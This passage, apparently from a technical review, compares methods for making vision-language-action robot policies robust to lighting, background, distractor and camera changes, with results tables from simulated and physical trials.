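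In the other groups, by contrast, reinforcement learning also reduced the relative drop, often by more than half. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the demonstrations follow the planner's tidy paths, so a policy that imitates them gets no examples of recovering from a failed grasp. The reinforcement-learning policy failed many grasps during training and learned to try again. But both versions trained with the same 16 tables, and Liu and colleagues think neither method produces visual robustness beyond the variation in its training scenes.

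The results for RIPT-VLA are similar. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards only success. On LIBERO-Plus, the two models' success rates were within 3 percentage points of each other in each of the lighting, background, noise and camera tests. The extra training had few useful attempts to learn from, because the method skips any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and a model that already succeeds 97% of the time will produce many groups without a failure.

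Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's success rate in altered conditions yet widen the gap between those conditions and the training ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, fine-tuned π0 on three simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO-Plus. Average success rose from 36.6% to 66.6% in the training conditions and from 29.2% to 48.1% in the altered ones, so the relative drop between them grew from 20% to 28%. Because the altered conditions mix visual changes with new instructions and starting positions, this result does not show that the policy became more sensitive to appearance.

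### Adding a reason to ignore the background

If reward alone does not show which changes matter, designers can build that information into training. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, did so with two extra training objectives. For each image, they make two altered copies:

- In the first copy, they remove the distractor and replace the background, so the correct action stays the same.
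- In the second copy, they move or turn the target object, so the correct action may change.

They then compare the policy's action probabilities for the original image, *p*, with those for a copy, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = sum over actions of *p*(*a*) × log(*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*(*a*))

Suppose the policy moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 on the original image, but with probability 0.5 each once the distractor is gone. The divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.19. If the probabilities had stayed the same, it would be zero. The full training loss is:

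loss = PPO loss + α × *D*(original, first copy) − β × min(*c*, *D*(original, second copy))

The α term penalises the policy for responding differently when the background changes, and the β term rewards it for responding differently when the target moves. The β reward is capped at *c* so that it doesn't dominate. Without the β term, a policy could reduce the α penalty by responding less to the image, although it would then lose reward from the task. SODA and SVEA also compared ordinary and altered images, but they matched features or value estimates, while this method matches actions.

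Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on a simulated task like Liu and colleagues', with one distractor on the table. Both versions of each model started from the same imitation-trained checkpoint. These are the zero-shot success rates over three training runs with 128 episodes each:

| Test | OpenVLA, PPO only | OpenVLA, extra objectives | π0.5, PPO only | π0.5, extra objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
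| New table textures | 86.98% | 94.53% | 63.54% | 80.21% |
| New lighting | 72.14% | 80.47% | 28.54% | 51.67% |
| New target positions | 83.59% | 90.63% | 56.46% | 69.38% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 distractors | 68.88% | 82.36% | 36.46% | 50.21% |
| Average | 77.90% | 87.00% | 46.25% | 62.87% |

The test with a new target position does not measure robustness to appearance, because it requires a different movement. With that test excluded, average success rose from 76.0% to 85.8% for OpenVLA and from 42.8% to 60.7% for π0.5, slightly larger gains than with it included. With eight distractors, half of them objects unseen in training, success rose from 56% to 72% for OpenVLA and from 21% to 33% for π0.5.

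The gains under new lighting are the most informative, because neither copy changes the lighting. The α term alone produced most of these gains, raising π0.5's success from 28.5% to 44.6%. The β term alone added only 1.7 points to the overall average and slightly lowered success with new target positions, but the two terms together worked best.

It is less clear that comparing actions caused the improvement, because Peng and colleagues did not test PPO with the same background-swapped images used as ordinary data augmentation. Their policy may have improved partly because it trained on more varied images. Their method also requires labels for the pixels that belong to the robot, target and plate, which the simulator provides. They suggest that a segmentation model could identify those pixels in real images.

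The extra objectives had limited benefit for changes in camera angle. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 with cameras turned by up to 20° and made the first copy from another camera angle. Within that range, success was about 71% with or without the objectives. At 28°, success fell to 33% with them and 21% without.

π0.5's 28.5% under new lighting looks very different from the 96% it reached on LIBERO-Plus. In Peng and colleagues' task it had only an outside camera, and the lighting never changed during fine-tuning. The tasks and the lighting tests differ as well, so the two scores can't settle which factor matters most. They do show that robustness belongs to a whole set-up of model, cameras and training, and that the name of the pretrained model is a poor guide to it.

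Training for consistent actions also works without reinforcement learning. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on demonstrations to give the same actions when the input changes in ways that don't matter. An algorithm tracked which disturbances did the most harm and chose those more often for training. They also trained the models to cope with errors in the actions. Average success across 17 disturbances rose by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. The disturbances included image noise, colour changes, lighting and extra objects, as well as non-visual changes.

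### From the simulator to a physical robot

Liu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning policies only in simulation, while Li and colleagues also tested theirs on a physical two-armed robot. Their method, DRIVE, runs eight attempts from the same starting conditions and gives each successful attempt a larger bonus the less it resembles the others. A policy that has learned several ways to complete a task may have an alternative when a new scene disrupts its usual one.

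They trained the policies in a simulator adjusted to match the robot's cameras, workspace and lighting, then ran 20 physical trials per task and condition:

| Task and method | Unaltered | Distractors | New background | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring a bell, ordinary reinforcement learning | 80% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Ring a bell, DRIVE | 85% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Press a stapler, ordinary reinforcement learning | 75% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
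| Press a stapler, DRIVE | 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |

Average success in the altered scenes rose from 64.1% to 73.3%, or from 77 to 88 successes in 120 trials. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The trials show that policies tuned in simulation can keep working on a real table with a new background or lamp, though less often. Li and colleagues did not test the imitation-trained starting model on the robot, so the trials do not show whether reinforcement learning itself made the physical robot more or less robust.

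Morgan and colleagues checked more directly whether simulated tests predict physical ones. They trained ACT from scratch on physical demonstrations of five of their tasks and tested it without changes and under six changes, four of them changes of colour in the object, table, background or light. Across the 35 combinations of task and condition, a straight line relating simulated to physical success accounted for only about half of the variation (*R*² = 0.49):

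simulated success = 0.86 × physical success + 15.1

On this line, a physical success rate of 40% corresponds to about 50% in simulation. Simulation matched hardware better on the relative effects of the changes. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate without changes, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Some of that must be chance, because a success rate near 50% from 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points. A simulator like theirs is therefore more useful for estimating how much a new table colour will lower the success rate than for predicting the success rate itself. The check covered one small imitation-trained policy and did not include a moved camera, blur or any VLA.

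Physical tests can also expose failures that simulated distractor tests miss. Tsagkas and colleagues put three to five extra objects around the target of a physical robot arm controlled by w²VLA. The model's heatmap still highlighted the right object, and the arm performed the right skill in every trial. But the arm made proper contact with the target in only 66.7% of trials, down from 100%, because the gripper sometimes closed on empty air.
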